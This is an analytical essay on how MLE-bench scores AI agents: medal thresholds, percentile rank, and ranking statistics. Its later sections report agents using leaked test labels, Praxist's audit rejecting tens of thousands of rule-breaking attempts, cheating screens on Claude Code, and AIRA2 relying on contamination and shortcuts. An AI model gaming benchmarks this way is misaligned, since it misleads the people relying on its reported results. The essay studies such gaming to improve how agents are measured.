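Some valid submissions that miss a medal are almost as good as the ones that win. The medal thresholds come from human leaderboards, and where many teams scored nearly the same, a tiny difference in score determines whether a run wins a medal. Part of the gap between valid submissions and medals therefore depends on how MLE-bench measures success, though other features of the benchmark narrow the gap by making medals too easy to win.

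### Close scores and different medals

The cactus competition, where only a perfect score wins a medal, is the clearest case. According to *MLE-World*, a submission that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the entries but gets no medal. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, so the model misorders only one in 25,000 pairs made up of a photograph with a cactus and one without. If the test set had 1,000 photographs with cacti and 500 without, that would be 20 of 500,000 pairs, and a single blurred photograph could cause all 20 errors.

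Chan and colleagues list three other competitions as crowded, meaning that the top and median scores hardly differ. They are the competition on toxic comments and two practice competitions on tabular data, from December 2021 and May 2022.

In one run on the toxic comments competition, an improvement of 0.0013 in score took an agent from no medal to gold. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes this run by Praxist, an agent that passes findings from one round of parallel experiments to the next. Praxist's first solution, based on the language model BERT, scored 0.98620, just short of the bronze cutoff of 0.9864. A different training objective raised the score to 0.98657, enough for a medal. Averaging the predictions of four models gave 0.98749, just above the gold cutoff of 0.9874.

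Thresholds can also give two agents very different medal counts when each outscores the other about equally often. Li and colleagues compared Praxist with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. In the 70 competitions where both had a score, Claude Code did better in 36, Praxist did better in 33, and they tied in one. Yet over the whole benchmark, Praxist won 49 golds and Claude Code won 34. In a competition on grading essays, Claude Code scored 0.8312 and won no medal, while Praxist scored 0.8384 and won gold. In one on cassava diseases, a score of 0.9010 earned silver and 0.9021 earned gold.

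Near misses like these mostly make medal counts noisier. They don't necessarily widen the gap, because other runs land just above a cutoff. The average depends more on how high the cutoffs are.

### The part of the gap between the median and bronze

If MLE-bench counted every above-median run as a success, the gap would shrink by the share of runs that beat the median but win no medal. The results already given for seven agents show how much that would be:

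| Agent | Gap from valid to medal | Part between median and bronze | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview (2024) | 65.9 points | 12.5 points | 19% |
| FM Agent | 53.3 | 8.0 | 15% |
| MARS | 42.7 | 9.8 | 23% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 39.2 | 6.7 | 17% |
| MARS+ | 37.3 | 11.5 | 31% |
| MLEvolve | 34.7 | 10.7 | 31% |
| Pro² Agent, 24 hours | 29.3 | 13.3 | 45% |

For most of these agents, lowering the threshold from a medal to the median would close less than a third of the gap. The choice of threshold matters most for Pro² Agent, which has few runs below the median.

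Many of the runs in this part of the gap would need a noticeably better model to reach bronze, so even this part isn't simply an artefact of the thresholds. But the median is also a threshold, and on a crowded leaderboard it can be almost as hard to beat as the bronze cutoff. In the toxic comments competition, for example, a solution just below the median may be nearly as accurate as the winner's.

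### Nine competitions without a medal

*MLE-World* makes a different argument against medals. In nine of its 17 competitions, none of the 18 submissions from six versions of AIDE won one, so the medal rate could not show whether one version was better than another. The percentile ranks could:

| Competition | Human teams | Mean percentile rank, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying authors of horror stories | 1,242 | 40.1 to 55.4 |
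| Classifying leaves | 1,596 | 17.8 to 47.9 |
| Identifying dog breeds | 1,281 | 17.6 to 42.8 |
| Table of data, May 2022 | 1,152 | 27.5 to 36.6 |
| Recognising birds in recordings | 81 | 0.0 to 36.6 |
| Predicting New York taxi fares | 1,485 | 5.3 to 25.3 |
| Cleaning up scanned documents | 162 | 0.0 to 22.2 |
| Toxic comments | 4,539 | 7.0 to 20.8 |
| Rewriting Russian text in a standard form | 163 | 9.8 to 19.2 |

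The table supports the point about comparing agents, but it gives much less support to the idea that strict thresholds kept these agents from winning medals. In eight of the nine competitions, even the best version averaged below the median team. Invalid submissions count as zero and lower some averages, most of all in the bird competition, where three versions never produced a valid file. But an agent at the 20th percentile would be far from bronze under any reasonable threshold.

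The thresholds have more influence on the results of stronger agents, which are more often close to a cutoff.

### The case for percentile rank

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also prefer percentile rank, which they calculate as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the submission's place. The cactus submission with 0.99996 comes 151st out of 1,221, behind 150 teams with perfect scores, so P = 100 × 1,070 / 1,220 = 87.7.

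They give three reasons for using percentile rank. It is continuous, so it allows finer comparisons. It covers the whole range of results, so it captures real progress that medal counts miss, such as an agent improving from the 5th to the 55th percentile in a hard competition. It is also less sensitive to noise, because a small random change in score can't switch a result from complete failure to complete success.

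The choice of measure can reverse the order of two agents. On 30 competitions with 24 hours each, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher percentile rank, but CobraAgent, from the Dalpha Team, won more medals:

| | AIRA2 | CobraAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile rank | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| Any medal | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Silver or gold | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Gold | 41.1% | 16.7% |

About a quarter of CobraAgent's runs ended with a bronze, compared with 7% of AIRA2's, but CobraAgent's runs without a medal must have been much worse. If the medal-winning runs of both agents had an average rank of 90, the remaining runs would average about 59 for AIRA2 and 8 for CobraAgent. A user who wants a competitive solution as often as possible might prefer CobraAgent, while one who wants to avoid very poor solutions would prefer AIRA2. AIRA2 had eight GPUs and CobraAgent had one, so the comparison doesn't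 show which is better designed.

Percentile rank doesn't solve the problem of crowded leaderboards. *MLE-World* reports that in the competition on rewriting English text, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. In the cactus competition, a perfect submission only ties with the 150 perfect teams, so it beats the same 87.7% of entries as a submission scoring 0.99996. The two submissions get completely different results under the medal system.

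### Medals as a way to rank agents

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tested whether a continuous score would separate agents better than medals do. It used the released results of 27 agents on 74 MLE-bench competitions, scored the same runs in different ways, and counted how many statistically distinguishable groups the top ten agents formed under each.

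The count starts with the best agent, which leads the first group. Each agent further down the ranking joins the current group unless it is significantly worse than the group's leader, in which case it starts a new one. To judge significance, the researchers shuffled the agents' names within each competition. If two agents are equally good, it shouldn't matter which name belongs to which result, so a real difference much larger than the shuffled ones is unlikely to be luck. They set the test so that the chance of any false split in the ranking is at most 5%.

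Their continuous score places each submission between the median team and the gold cutoff:

s = (score − median) / (gold cutoff − median)

Negative scores become 0, and scores above 3 become 3. If the median is 0.860 and the gold cutoff is 0.870, a submission with 0.865 gets 0.5 and one with 0.890 gets 3. A second version of the score gives no credit beyond gold, so its maximum is 1.

| Scoring method | Distinguishable groups in the top ten | Saturation index |
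|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 4 | 0.10 |
| Continuous, up to gold | 3 | 0.52 |
| Continuous, with credit beyond gold | 3 | 0.73 |

The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the first agent's average lead over the fifth, divided by the standard deviation of their differences across competitions and multiplied by the fourth root of the number of competitions. An index near 1 means that the differences among the top five agents are within noise, while one near 0 means that the agents are clearly separated. On MLE-bench, the first agent led the fifth by about 0.52 standard deviations when agents were scored by medals, but by only 0.19 when the full continuous score was used.

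Dong and colleagues attribute the worse result to the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics, in which a few competitions produce extreme values. When the median and the gold cutoff are very close, a slight lead over the human teams can earn the maximum score of 3, as much as reaching the gold cutoff in three other competitions. A few such results add a lot of noise to the average. A medal count avoids this because no competition can contribute more than one medal.

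This is a good reply to the claim that medals are too coarse to compare the leading agents, but a weaker one to the case for percentile rank, which the researchers didn't test on MLE-bench. Their continuous score gives zero to everything at or below the median, so, like a medal, it doesn't reflect an improvement from the 5th to the 40th percentile. Percentile rank would reflect that improvement and, unlike their score, can't produce extreme values.

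Medals may become less useful as agents improve, because a single threshold distinguishes agents only while some pass and others fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, Dong and colleagues found three distinguishable groups among the top ten models when they used the contest score. When they counted only whether a model reached the median human's score, all ten fell into one group, because five models passed in 39 of the 40 contests. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score split the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest. Medals still distinguished agents on MLE-bench, but the strongest agents already win them in about three quarters of the competitions.

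The rescoring also leaves open whether the medal thresholds are set at a fair level, because a very strict test can rank candidates well and still fail most of them.

### Known faults in the competitions

Chan and colleagues list known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions, including the three with crowded leaderboards. They have postponed fixing them until a second version of the benchmark, to avoid invalidating existing results. Until then, they ask developers to keep the faulty competitions in their overall scores.

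| Problem | Competitions | Likely effect on the gap between valid submissions and medals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers leak to the agent | 4 | Narrows it |
| Scores crowded together | 3 | Probably widens it |
| Test data lack necessary information | 1 | Widens it |
| Sample submission lacks columns | 1 | Unclear |
| Faulty test set for speech recognition | 1 | Unclear |
| Checksums of the data files don't match | 1 | Probably none |

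The three crowded competitions each had more than 1,000 teams, so only a tenth of entries get a medal. A solution about as good as everyone else's will usually not get one, even though it is also about as good as the winner's.

The competition on magnetic interactions is missing its molecular structures. The competition on catheters has an incomplete sample submission, which could lead an agent to submit a file that the grader rejects. That would lower the valid rate as well as the medal rate.

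The test set for the speech recognition competition has two faults. It contains a much wider range of labels than it should, which probably makes the task harder, and it includes speakers who appear in the training data, which makes the task easier.

### Medals from leaked answers

In the four competitions with leaks, information available to the agent reveals some or all of the test answers. They involve recognising gestures, locating smartphones, segmenting kidney tissue and predicting which requests for free pizza succeed. Chan and colleagues describe a perfect score as trivial to achieve in two of them.

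Agents don't always use a leak when there is one. In *MLE-World*, AIDE won medals with 14 of its 18 submissions to the pizza competition, but none was gold. Perfect predictions would have won gold, so these medals probably came from ordinary modelling.

The public leaderboard marks entries whose developers report that their agent used leaked test labels. In a copy from April 2026, two entries had the mark:

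| Agent | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| LoongFlow | 77.3% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% |

Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the highest score on the leaderboard. The four known leaks can account for at most 4 of its roughly 58 medals per pass, or 5.3 percentage points. Without those medals it would still score at least 72.4%, above the 61.3% of MLEvolve, the best unmarked entry at the time. Its lead was largest in the High split, at 29 points, where the best unmarked entries won medals in 42.2% of runs. The pizza competition belongs to the Low split, so at most three of the leaks could be in the High split, and they could account for no more than 20 points of that lead.

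This calculation covers only the leaks on the list, and Disarray may have used others. The mark also depends on what developers disclose, so an unmarked entry may include medals won through leaks that its developers didn't notice.

Audits of other benchmarks suggest this is a real risk. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded human results on 11. They then read the code of every solution and found that in five of the 11 cases the agent had relied on contaminated data or models, shortcuts in the benchmark, or models already trained for a nearly identical task, none of which was visible from the scores alone.

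### What Praxist's audit changed

Li and colleagues audited Praxist's results in a similar way before reporting them. Praxist builds new solutions from the findings of earlier ones, so one improper solution can contaminate many later ones. Whenever they found a problem, they therefore excluded the whole line of descent. They rejected 90,423 attempts, an average of about 1,200 per competition. Of these, 85,960 broke the integrity rules and 4,463 were invalid for other reasons.

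The audit changed the reported result in nine competitions. In each, the researchers replaced Praxist's contaminated submission with its best one from a clean line of work. Seven of the replacements still won medals, five gold and two silver, and the other two won nothing. The total fell by only two medals, from 62 (82.7%) to 60 (80.0%), even though the audit rejected many more attempts.

Praxist's 80.0% is still not comparable with the 71% to 76% of the other leading systems. For each competition, Li and colleagues report the attempt with the best official score among those that passed the audit. Other agents have to choose an attempt without knowing the test scores, which lowered the results of the agents tested by Brilliantov and colleagues by up to 15.6 percentage points. Praxist's figure also comes from a single pass through the benchmark.

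Cheating checks also affected the comparison with Claude Code. A separate screen for severe violations left Claude Code without a score in five competitions, two of which are on the list of known leaks, and all five count as missed medals. Claude Code won 55 medals in the other 70 competitions, so five more would have tied it with Praxist's 60. The difference in their medal rates may therefore depend entirely on how the researchers treated those five competitions, although the difference in golds does not.

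### Old leaderboards and new tools

The replacement test sets can help or hurt an agent, especially where the medal cutoffs are close together. Apart from the slightly smaller training sets, there is no obvious reason for them to raise or lower medal rates on average.

Newer pretrained models give agents a clearer advantage, because the human scores on old leaderboards don't change. These models probably helped AIDE win its many golds for detecting insulting comments in *MLE-World*, where the model that wrote its programs had only nine billion parameters. Such golds are weak evidence of whether an agent could win a competition today.

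This advantage narrows the gap because ordinary modern solutions can earn medals. The 2024 agents had difficulty with more recent competitions, which fits this explanation, although those competitions may also be harder. The human teams had other advantages, such as more time, and the medal rates can't be used to determine how far these offset the agents' advantage.

### Memorised solutions

An agent might also win medals because its language model was trained on the winning solutions, many of which are public. The 2024 test found no sign of this in GPT-4o, whose medal rate was 8.4% with disguised competition descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

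The difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so the test can't rule out an effect of around two points, which would be almost a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Disguising the description also leaves the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise a competition from its files and column names.

More importantly, the test covered only GPT-4o, and the models that lead the benchmark in 2026 may have been trained on more discussion of these competitions and of MLE-bench itself. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of their own agent's improvement comes from reasoning and how much from recall. They note that a longer search could simply give the model more chances to recall a winning solution from its training data, which would make extra runtime look more productive than it is.

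They also defend using such knowledge, arguing that human researchers read earlier work and that an agent that starts from the best published solution could try to improve on it. That is a reasonable goal for practical engineering, but the medal rate is supposed to measure something else. Medals won through recall narrow the gap on these 75 competitions without making the agent more competitive on a new problem.
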